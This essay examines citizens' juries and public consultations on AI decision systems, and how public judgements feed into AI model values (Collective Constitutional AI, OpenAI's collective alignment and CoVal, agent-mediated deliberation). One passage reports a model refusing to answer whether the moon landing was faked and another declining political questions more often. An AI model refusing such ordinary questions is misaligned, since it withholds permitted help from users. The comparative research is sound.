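Confidence intervals account for chance, but not for possible differences between people who apply to join a jury and those who don't. The 2019 juries had 451 applicants, 271 in Manchester and 180 in Coventry. Of the 36 jurors, 32 came through an advertisement on the job website Indeed. The Coventry organisers also advertised on a volunteering website, but only two jurors came that way, too few to explain why Coventry gave System B eight more votes than Manchester.

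Recruiting jurors through a job website may have affected their verdict on an AI system for screening job applicants, because many of the site's users are looking for work and may care more than most people about getting feedback on a failed application. The £500 payment probably attracted people who would never go to a political meeting, but it also favoured those who had five free days and needed the money. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the juries may have under-represented people over 75, who were much less likely than other adults to use the internet.

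Matching the jurors to the census corrects some of this. Half were men and half were women, and the age groups were close to England's. Graduates made up 33% of jurors and 27% of the population, while people with few or no school qualifications made up 28% of jurors and 36% of the population. About 64% of both the jurors and the national sample were uncomfortable with full automation. But that question didn't mention explanation, so a group could match the country on this answer and still be unusually keen on explanations or indifferent to them.

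The organisers of another UK jury asked applicants a question closer to the jury's topic. Ford, Oswald and colleagues (2020), in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, chose 18 people from 227 applicants partly by how willing they were to let researchers use their medical records. The AI juries' organisers could likewise have asked applicants to choose between Systems A, B and C.

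Some theorists object to choosing jurors by their opinions because they think it treats views as fixed, when discussion is supposed to shape them (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*). Jurors may therefore change the views they applied with, but a lopsided starting group could still skew the verdict.

It is possible to work out how different the people who stay away would have to be to overturn a verdict. Let $a$ be the share of the public who would apply, and suppose that, after deliberating, support for an option would be $d$ percentage points lower among everyone else. The jury then overstates the whole public's support by

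$$(1-a)\,d.$$

Street and colleagues' recruiters contacted 3,043 eligible members of an opt-in research panel, and 102 (3.4%) expressed interest. With $a$ that low, nearly all of $d$ becomes error, and selecting more jurors from the same applicants doesn't reduce it. System C would lose its majority in the stroke case only if $d$ reached about 37 points, whereas 6 points would be enough for System B to lose its majority in recruitment. Self-selection is therefore a serious worry for the recruitment verdict but less so for the healthcare ones.

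#### Invitations by lottery

The organisers of the 2023 Australian jury on AI in healthcare invited randomly chosen households instead of advertising. According to Frost and colleagues, an algorithm then picked 31 of the volunteers to match the population on gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Thirty took part and 28 finished. Invitations can reach people who wouldn't see an advert, such as those with secure jobs who don't browse job adverts. But people can still decline, so the lottery removes self-selection only from the choice of whom to invite.

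In the Norwegian poll on public-sector AI, under 1% of the people invited took part, and those with higher education were nearly three times as likely to do so as the rest. They made up 61% of participants but only 37% of those invited, which implies participation rates of about 1.4% for them and 0.5% for everyone else. One example can't establish who usually accepts, and a five-hour online event may attract different people from a five-day jury that pays £500.

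Even with a response rate this low, a lottery has an advantage over an advertisement because organisers know whom they invited and can check how participants differ from that group. Nobody knows how many people saw an advertisement and ignored it.

### When anyone can take part

California tried the opposite approach in May 2026, when it opened its online consultation programme, Engaged California, to every resident for the first time and asked how AI was affecting their work and what the state should do. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes a period of public input followed by live discussions among a smaller group that reflects the state's workforce. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026).

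The discussions involved a lottery, but it was only for people who had taken part in the first phase and said they were interested, according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. Such a lottery can balance occupations or regions among the volunteers, but it excludes anyone who never visited the website.

More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The October announcement, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

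A random sample of 2,700 would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but that doesn't apply when people choose to take part. Jeffery Marino, who directs the state office that runs the programme, told Government Technology that the programme's findings depend on how well the state publicises the chance to take part. Staff use a language model to find themes in the comments and sort them for the final report, whereas the Australian jurors wrote their own recommendations.

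Open participation is a poor way to find out how common a concern is, but a good way to discover concerns that organisers hadn't thought of. The UK jurors, for example, considered three systems that gave them no opportunity to object to data centres. The Californian report also can't be compared directly with the juries, because it covers AI policy in general rather than automated decisions, and no group of experts answered the same questions.

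An earlier project in the same state had a more rigorous design. *California Considers*, the Deliberative Democracy Lab's deliberative poll on the state's future, included a representative sample of more than 700 Californians. It also had two control groups, only one of which received the video briefing. Comparing the control groups with each other can show the effect of the briefing alone, and comparing participants with the briefed group can show what discussion adds.

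### Auditing a jury

Few organisers can afford a second jury. Auditing how they ran the first one is cheaper. Frost and colleagues developed the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement (C-JuRI) framework for such audits, based on OECD guidelines published in 2021. It has 77 items under 14 criteria, which range from the purpose of the jury to respect for jurors' privacy. Evaluators draw evidence from jurors' questionnaire responses, transcripts of their discussions, and the organisers' documents.

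Frost and colleagues tried it out on the Australian AI jury, which had recommended a national charter among other things. They found evidence that the jury met 67 items, 11 of them with room for improvement. One item didn't apply, and six were questions they thought of too late to ask the jurors. The jury failed three:

- the organisers had not named everyone who influenced the design
- they had not told jurors who chose the evidence
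- the people who chose it had not publicly declared any conflicts of interest

The score of 67 out of 77 is less reassuring than it looks, because all three failures and several of the six missing questions concern control over the design or the evidence. Those missing questions include whether the jury's question was biased, whether facilitators steered jurors towards a conclusion and whether the evidence left out anything important. The pilot therefore provides the least evidence about the organisers' influence, where the studies of framing give most reason for concern.

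In the questionnaires, the share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%. Nearly a third thought they had too little time, which Frost and colleagues attribute partly to the breadth of the question. Three jurors disagreed that everyone had an equal opportunity to speak, and six commented that some people talked more than others. If a few people dominate the discussion, $r$ is probably higher and the jury's effective size smaller.

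The evaluation was not independent. Three of the four evaluators had helped to run the jury, one as its lead moderator. The fourth, invited for an outside view, worked at the same research centre. For items with a lot of evidence, the evaluators recorded only one or two examples, which can show that some jurors weighed trade-offs but not that most did. Frost and colleagues recommend that an independent evaluator watch future juries as they happen.

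None of the 77 items covers whether another jury would agree. The Australian jury meets the framework's requirement that everyone have an equal chance of selection, but its organisers held no second jury. The UK organisers held two juries, but these would fail that requirement because only people who saw an advertisement could apply.

### The same test for experts

Expert samples can have less sampling error than juries, but they have the same problem of self-selection. Of 170 physicians surveyed, 88% preferred explainable AI (Wilson interval 82% to 92%), and physicians who fill in a questionnaire alone don't influence one another. However, in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, 89% of the AI practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, the same as the share of UK jurors who came from a job website. Most of Loakman and Lin's respondents lived in Europe.

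Matching is also harder for experts, because researchers have no census of the profession to compare them with. A sample's gender balance, for example, can affect the result. In Pew Research Center's survey, 63% of the male experts and 36% of the female ones expected AI to be good for the United States. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that only about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. The gap with the public's 17% would then have been about 33 points instead of 39, so the experts' gender doesn't explain most of it. If women make up a quarter of the profession, the sample already reflects its gender balance and the 56% needs no such adjustment.

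A paired comparison of citizens and experts would need many groups of each. Suppose one jury of 18 citizens and one panel of 18 experts consider the same case, and $r$ is again 0.1. Each group then provides as much information as fewer than seven independent people, and if opinion is fairly evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 54 percentage points. A single pair could miss a gap as large as the 44 points between Coventry and Manchester in support for System B. The margin falls to about 24 points with five groups of each kind, and to 17 with ten.

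## Whose judgement should count when publics and experts differ

If a large paired comparison found that citizens and experts disagree about an automated decision, we would need to know why before deciding whose judgement should prevail. They might have understood the question differently, known different things, had different interests or held different values. No study of automated decisions has separated these four sources of disagreement, and no panel of experts has deliberated on the UK jurors' question. The examples below can therefore illustrate each source but not show how much it matters.

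Of the possible reasons for disagreement, the easiest to check is that the two groups understood the question differently. Van der Veer and colleagues note that people who agree on the importance of explainability can mean different things by it, such as access to the source code or the ability to contest a decision. The UK jurors were voting on whether anyone could trace the system's reasoning. A data protection lawyer who insists on an explanation for kidney patients may only want them to have grounds for an appeal, and a juror who chose System C might agree to that. Researchers can address this by rewording the question and asking both groups again.

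If the groups have different information, they need to share it. The UK jurors, who didn't discuss bias in the stroke case, might have voted differently if specialists had told them how medical data can be skewed. Experts can lack information too. A data scientist whom the police have never stopped may not know what it is like to be a suspect.

Sharing information won't remove a difference that comes from people's roles. A physician has to answer for a diagnosis and a patient doesn't, which gives the physician an extra reason to want an explanation. A hospital could weaken that reason by making clear who is responsible when an approved system is wrong. If the physicians then stopped objecting to System C, their earlier preference would have been a poor guide to what is best for patients.

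Differences in values can remain after all of this. In the police case, one juror thought an explanation could rehabilitate "a person who is in real need of direction", while another emphasised System C's lower risk to the public. Even if they agreed on how many offenders an explanation would help, they might disagree about how much risk that help was worth. Experts and the public can differ in the same way, and the surveys suggested they might do so over fairness and performance. More evidence may not settle such a disagreement, so somebody has to decide whose values count.

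### The case for deliberating publics

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, makes two main arguments for giving ordinary citizens authority. One is that diverse groups reason well. *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (Landemore, 2012) relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individual ones, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places.

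She imagines three members of the French parliament choosing a city in which to test a new programme. Marseille is worth 7 out of 10, Paris 8, Grenoble 9 and Caen 10. The first member wants a big city and suggests Marseille. The second replies that Paris is a better big city. The third objects that Paris is expensive and proposes Grenoble, which reminds the first that Caen is about the same size and less polluted. Nobody began with Caen. They reached it because each suggestion helped someone past the point where they were stuck, and three people who thought exactly alike might never have got beyond Marseille.

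The theorem holds only if the problem is hard, the people are reasonably competent and get stuck in different places, and the group has more than a handful of members drawn from a large population. It also assumes an "oracle", meaning that people can recognise a better solution once someone proposes it. Landemore calls her argument purely a priori and accepts that applying it to real democracies would take more work.

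The oracle is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to the UK jurors' question. The three politicians can agree that Grenoble beats Paris because they use the same scale, but a juror who cares most about rehabilitation and one who cares most about public safety have no shared scale for scoring Systems A and C. The theorem is more helpful when people agree on the goal and are looking for ways to reach it, such as finding out why a recruitment system overlooks good applicants. It therefore supports giving citizens a role mainly in solving problems, rather than in judging which values should come first.

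Yes-or-no questions, such as whether to use a system at all, pose another difficulty. With only two options, anyone who can recognise the wrong one will always end up with the right one, so one such person could solve the problem without a group. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) also criticises the informal versions of the theorem circulating among democratic theorists as inaccurate. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* develops a model that needs no oracle, in which choosing citizens by lottery makes better use of diversity than elections or rule by experts. However, diversity alone is not enough to show that democratic deliberation beats every alternative.

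Landemore also argues that people who live with the consequences of a decision should have a say in it. This argument doesn't require citizens to reason better than experts. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticises a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

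The view that those affected should decide creates a problem for juries, because the people most affected by a decision are often not a cross-section of the public. Almost anyone might have a stroke, but most members of a representative jury will never face prosecution. On that view, suspects and victims of crime may deserve more seats than a lottery would give them.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, add that a public body can earn trust by being independent. They compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to chase a hare only for fear that the others will leave first. Likewise, each company or country would prefer a shared slowdown but fears that its rivals will carry on. They need assurance that the others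 will slow down too, which requires verification and a witness whom every side trusts. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

This argument is about the pace of AI development, but it could also apply to decisions about individuals. A rival company could trust an assembly to be impartial without thinking that the members understood AI better than the company's own engineers. Similarly, a jury with no stake in a police contract might be more credible than the developer who hopes to win it, if the organisers were also independent.

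### The case for competence

The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that citizens are competent to choose even the goals of policy. In *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), he argues that bias, partisanship and a lack of incentive to think carefully distort people's views about values as much as their views about facts. He adds that many students in introductory political philosophy classes fail to understand the most basic issues, even though their grades depend on it.

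Part of this criticism applies much more to elections than to juries. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. Each UK juror had one of 18 votes and five paid days to learn. The concern about bias is harder to dismiss, because people can listen to a week of evidence and still use it to defend what they already believed.

Peter Singer made a more positive case for moral expertise in 1972. He argued that someone who is familiar with moral arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who lacks that familiarity and time. The health policy analyst who asked the RSA's jurors why a machine shouldn't help to ration treatment, when professionals already do, tested their consistency in much this way. But the exchange also suggests that experts can improve a jury's reasoning without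 having more votes than the jurors.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano accepts that some people think better than others about what society should aim for. But he argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015) that people with different values have no shared standard for identifying the better thinkers. Any official test of moral competence would be partisan, and those who failed it would have good reason to think that the state cared less about their interests. Deferring to experts on automated decisions raises a similar problem. The professionals at the ICO's roundtables disagreed about whether AI should meet a higher standard of explanation than people do, so somebody would have to decide which of them to follow.

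In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) also gives historical evidence that people need power to protect their interests, citing the economic historian Gavin Wright on the American South. Black southerners lost a large share of educational resources after they lost the vote in the late nineteenth century, and regained much of it soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. This is good evidence against leaving decisions to a well-informed few, but weaker evidence for juries, since a jury of 18 gives a vote to hardly any of the people affected.

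### Citizens choose the ends and experts the means

Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, including how to trade them off when they conflict, while legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Brennan compares this to a yacht whose owner chooses the destination and can fire the captain, but doesn't need to know how to sail.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a blog post from August 2026, applies a similar division to AI. Assemblies would decide beforehand which values matter and how much risk is acceptable, and would review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, work that can require speed and access to dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within limits an assembly had helped set.

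Brennan objects that a yacht owner can at least tell Bermuda from Haiti, whereas citizens often can't tell whether a government has pursued their aims well. If unemployment doubles under a party elected to reduce it, the party may have failed or done as well as anyone could in terrible conditions. Christiano now accepts part of this criticism. He used to think experts only had to pursue citizens' aims, but the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that experts are doing so. He thinks citizens can get this confidence without becoming experts, because competing parties, interest groups and scientists have reasons to point out when someone relies on seriously deficient evidence.

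How easily citizens can check the results of AI decision-making depends on the decision. A hospital can publish the number of strokes its system missed, which lets the public judge roughly how well it works, but a police force has no similar figure for wrong prosecutions. The independent audits that several citizens' juries demanded would help, but auditors also need someone to tell them what counts as an error.

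#### The value judgement inside an accuracy figure

In the UK juries, jurors decided how much explanation to give up for accuracy, and specialists would build the system. This resembles the division of work Christiano recommends, but the accuracy figures already involved a value judgement, because they gave a missed stroke and a false alarm equal weight. Nussberger and colleagues similarly told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, without distinguishing between kinds of mistake.

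Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have had a stroke. System C, which is 95% accurate, misses 40 of the strokes and raises 10 false alarms. System B, which is 85% accurate, misses only 5 but raises 145 false alarms. (These splits are invented, but they match the jurors' accuracy figures.) If a missed stroke is $k$ times as harmful as a false alarm, System B does less harm when

$$5k + 145 < 40k + 10, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad k > \frac{135}{35} \approx 3.9.$$

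Anyone who thinks a missed stroke is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm should then prefer the "less accurate" system, even if they don't care about explanations.

A developer makes the same judgement when setting up a single system. Many systems estimate the probability $p$ that a patient has had a stroke, and raise the alarm if it is high enough. An alarm does less expected harm than silence when $1-p < kp$, or

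$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

If a false alarm and a missed stroke are equally bad, the system should raise the alarm when the probability of a stroke is above 50%. If a missed stroke is nine times as bad, it should do so above 10%. A developer who maximises accuracy has chosen the 50% threshold, perhaps without realising that this is a value judgement. In the police case, a developer would also have to choose what to predict. A system trained to forecast arrests doesn't necessarily forecast crimes, because arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

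This is consistent with Christiano's view, since citizens could choose $k$ as one of the trade-offs he assigns to them. They would need to know what a false alarm does to a patient, which supports Brennan's point that people can't choose sensible aims without knowing the downsides. Jurors can learn that in a few days. The more serious problem is that they can't choose $k$ if the developer treats it as a technical detail and never mentions it.

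Citizens and experts would therefore have to consult each other repeatedly. Developers could show a jury how many strokes and false alarms to expect under several values of $k$, and the jury could choose one and revisit that choice after seeing the system's results. Christiano allows for something like this when he writes that citizens may rethink their aims after seeing the results of pursuing them.

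### From a verdict to what is right

Thirty-one of 36 jurors chose System C for strokes, but this doesn't prove that hospitals ought to use it, just as the physicians' preference for explainable AI doesn't prove that hospitals ought to buy it. The juries disagreed about recruitment, so if a jury's verdict made a policy right, partial explanations of recruitment decisions would be right in Coventry but not in Manchester.

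Preferences can still be part of what makes a policy right. An explanation is worth more to patients who want one, so a hospital has less reason to give up accuracy for explanations that few patients want. But this argument depends on what patients want, and most jurors were guessing what they would want after a stroke.

A verdict might also make a rule legitimate even if the rule is mistaken. Christiano argues that people disagree deeply about justice and tend to be biased by their own experience, so the fair response is to give everyone equal power over the decision. Someone on the losing side can think the outcome is wrong and still accept it as binding. In Christiano's view, a majority loses this authority if it violates basic liberal or democratic rights. For example, a large vote for System C could not justify denying an appeal to members of one ethnic group.

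The argument works better for elections than for juries, because people outside a jury have no vote. A fair lottery would at least give everyone an equal chance of a seat, but advertising for jurors on a job website does not. A jury's verdict is therefore easier to defend as advice to an elected or otherwise accountable body than as a binding rule. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further, arguing that research on AI and democracy should focus on enduring publics instead of temporary assemblies.

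Landemore admits that consulting an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. That is a good reason to begin with an imperfect process, but it doesn't settle how much authority the results have before anyone corrects them.

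Whether people accept a decision is a different question from whether it is legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 181 online workers on policies such as a higher minimum wage. All of them faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore other participants' views and hear recordings of their experiences considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. This is encouraging for juries, which also let people hear why others disagree. But a persuasive display could also make an unfair decision more acceptable, so perceived legitimacy can't show that the losers ought to accept the result.

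Finally, a verdict can be evidence of what is right, at least if some answers are better than others. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more likely the verdict would be if it were correct:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{verdict})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{verdict})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

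If someone thinks there is an even chance that System C is the right choice, and juries would back it 90% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, a verdict in its favour should raise their confidence to about 82%. If the framing is so slanted that juries would also back it 60% of the time when it is wrong, their confidence should rise only to 60%. If juries would back it equally often whether it is right or wrong, even a unanimous vote is no evidence. Similarly, experts' verdict is weak evidence if their professional interests would have led them to it whether or not it was right.

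### Who gets heard in the discussion

Choosing jurors by lottery can give people an equal chance of taking part without giving them equal influence over the discussion. The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young raised unequal influence as an objection to deliberative democracy in the 1990s. Sanders argued that some people are better than others at making arguments that sound reasonable, and that groups listen more to high-status members. Young argued that when groups prefer calm, orderly argument, they favour educated speakers and discount people who express themselves through stories or emotion. If they are right, a jury's verdict may mostly reflect the opinions of its most confident members.

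This is a serious worry for a subject as technical as AI. Christiano notes that political knowledge rises with wealth and education, and confidence in discussing algorithms probably does too. One of the Austrian job-seekers thought she was too stupid for the task, and several members of the Australian jury said that some people talked more than others. The blog post *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) cites evidence from social psychology that groups can silence minority opinions and become more extreme.

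One answer is to design discussions that counteract this. In *Think You Can Do Better Than Our Politicians?*, a summary of her 2026 book, Landemore compares a good assembly to a party whose hostess draws out the shy, by which she means anyone who feels disempowered as well as the naturally quiet. She reports that even the shyest members of the French assemblies she observed felt empowered by the end. But these members may still have had little influence, and they may have gained confidence by adopting the views of those who spoke first.

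The UK organisers divided each jury into groups as small as three, which makes it harder for anyone to stay silent, and had jurors vote anonymously. A secret ballot protects a juror who disagrees with the loudest speaker but is afraid to say so. The ballot doesn't help if nobody made the argument that would have persuaded the others, so it works best when witnesses present both sides.

Young's own remedy was to value other ways of speaking, including storytelling. The recordings Fulay and colleagues used come close to this, because participants heard about one another's lives as well as hearing their arguments. Another option is to let disadvantaged people talk among themselves first, as the RSA did with young men from ethnic minorities. Their conclusions could then go to a mixed jury as evidence.

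Unequal influence is a reason to measure influence in both public and expert groups. It doesn't justify preferring experts by default, because a senior consultant can silence junior doctors just as easily. Organisers could record everyone's vote before the discussion and check whether the group moves towards the initial views of its most educated or senior members. Such a shift could also mean that those members had better arguments, so organisers would need to compare the group's final views with those of similar people who received the same evidence but did not discuss it.

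## Using public judgements to set the values of AI models

Even if everyone agreed on whose judgement should count, a developer would still have to turn that judgement into the behaviour of an AI model. The UK jurors voted on four cases, but a language model answers millions of different requests, and no jury can vote on each one. Developers therefore need judgements that also apply to cases people never considered.

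Since 2023, AI companies have tried several ways of getting them. A complete process has six steps:

1. Recruit people, ideally a group that reflects the population the model will serve.
2. Collect their judgements, either on proposed rules or on sample answers from a model.
3. Combine the judgements, which means deciding how much agreement is enough.
4. Write the result as principles a model can apply.
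5. Train a model on the principles.
6. Test whether its behaviour changed in the way people wanted.

The only comparison any of these projects makes is between public judgements and rules that AI developers wrote. No panel of experts answered the same questions, and few participants deliberated with other people. The projects are therefore better evidence of how developers can use or distort public judgements than of whether publics and experts differ.

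### Voting on principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) took a model through all six steps in *Collective Constitutional AI*, and believe they were the first to do so. They worked at the Collective Intelligence Project and at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. The model uses the principles to critique and revise its own answers (Fortune, 2026). It also produces pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely.

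The team recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a sizeable part of the public.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Everyone had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements left 275. One rejected statement was that the AI should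 report illegal activity, which a list of principles can't equip a model to do.

To combine the votes, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. A statement's score is the share of group A that agrees with it multiplied by the share of group B that agrees:

$$GAC = P(\text{agree}\mid A)\times P(\text{agree}\mid B).$$

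About 65% of participants were in the larger group. If 90% of that group and 30% of the other agreed with a statement, it would have 69% support overall but score only 0.27. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The threshold was much stricter than a majority, but it protected only minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to treat as a group. With two groups, most minorities were not protected.

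A strict threshold also excludes whatever people disagree about. Even the most popular system in the UK juries' police case, with 42% of the votes, would have scored only 0.18 if both groups had supported it equally, so none of the three options would have got into the constitution. The method selects rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as being honest and respectful, but doesn't address the trade-offs the juries considered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included each principle independently of the others and left the model to deal with conflicts between them.

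Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

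Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public's model seems to have declined to answer more often, perhaps because its principles stressed impartiality.

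Only the constitutions varied, so they caused these differences, but the experiment can't show which principle caused which difference. The team also had no direct measure of whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) said this had not yet been investigated, and cited earlier research in which specific principles steered the finer details of behaviour better than a few general ones. Companies have since started to test compliance more directly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's written rules.

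Voting on statements online involves much less deliberation than serving on a jury, so the votes are closer to first reactions in an opinion survey than to a verdict. The participants heard no witnesses, could not reply to one another's arguments and did not have to give reasons. A UK juror had about half a day for each case, while a Polis participant cast a few dozen votes on nearly as many subjects.

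The overlap of about half is also a poor measure of how much the public agrees with AI developers. Anthropic drew its principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its staff did not vote on the public's statements, and might have agreed with nearly all of them.

### Judging a model's answers

Asking people to judge particular answers avoids one weakness of voting on principles, because people see what a rule would mean in practice. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of this kind by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

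OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and did not ask participants to read the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

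The 80% agreement compares with 50% for random guessing, if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair. The model that ranked the answers had also learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than what the Spec says. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much.

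OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

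Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some and postponing or rejecting others. They considered risks that the participants had not, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged answers in isolation, so they might have approved of erotica without thinking about children's safety. When staff overruled them, the disagreement may have come more from different information than from different values. Telling the participants about the risks and asking again would have helped to show which it was, but OpenAI did not take even its final proposals back to them.

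#### Recording the reasons

OpenAI's newer work makes more use of people's reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same participants. For each request, they had also rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could write their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

The criteria often conflict. When a request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to leave out moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

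To check that the criteria capture what people care about, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individual participants preferred the answer that met the criteria better a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The lower figure is partly unavoidable, because no single score can match everyone's choices when people disagree.

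The scoring rule for the full dataset also favours the criteria OpenAI supplied. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give one of OpenAI's criteria an average of 8, its weight is 16. A criterion that a participant wrote is rated only by its author, because nobody else saw it, so a rating of 8 gives it a weight of 8, even if the other 15 people would have agreed with it.

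More recently, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, of whom 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. The respondents did not deliberate, and trusting experts with such decisions doesn't necessarily mean wanting them to choose a model's values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principles Anthropic now uses in training. Its lead authors work at the company, and they thank colleagues and external reviewers for feedback.

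OpenAI has written that deciding which values AI systems should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input". Its two studies collected people's input but did not have them deliberate. The polls that Meta and other companies held with Stanford did include deliberation, but they measured support for proposals. Someone would still have to turn those proposals into principles and train a model on them.

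### Agents that deliberate for people

Deliberation takes time, which is one reason companies rely on quick votes and rankings. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a way to save time in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another model drafts a policy and revises it during the discussion.

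In the main experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics. Each person tried three processes in random order, with a randomly chosen topic each time. In the first process, direct discussion, they talked with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In the second, their own AI agent talked with agents like these on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget without any discussion.

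Most participants preferred taking part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, their agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Agents did better than the single AI on all three of the study's measures of satisfaction, but the share of the gap they recovered varied. The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. By the published effect sizes, agents recovered about 58% of the gap when participants compared the three processes at the end, and 40% when they gave ratings during the discussions.

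The other discussants were simulated in all three processes, so the experiment is not evidence about discussion between people. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer a discussion with agents or with other humans, but they had not tried the latter. No experts took part for comparison.

#### Who wins an argument between agents

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI simulated the people as well as their agents. They measured each simulated person's influence by how close the final budget was to the one that person wanted. If $b_i$ is the percentage the person would give to priority $i$, and $g_i$ the percentage the group gave it,

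$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|b_i - g_i|.$$

Someone who wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 would score 80 if the group split it equally.

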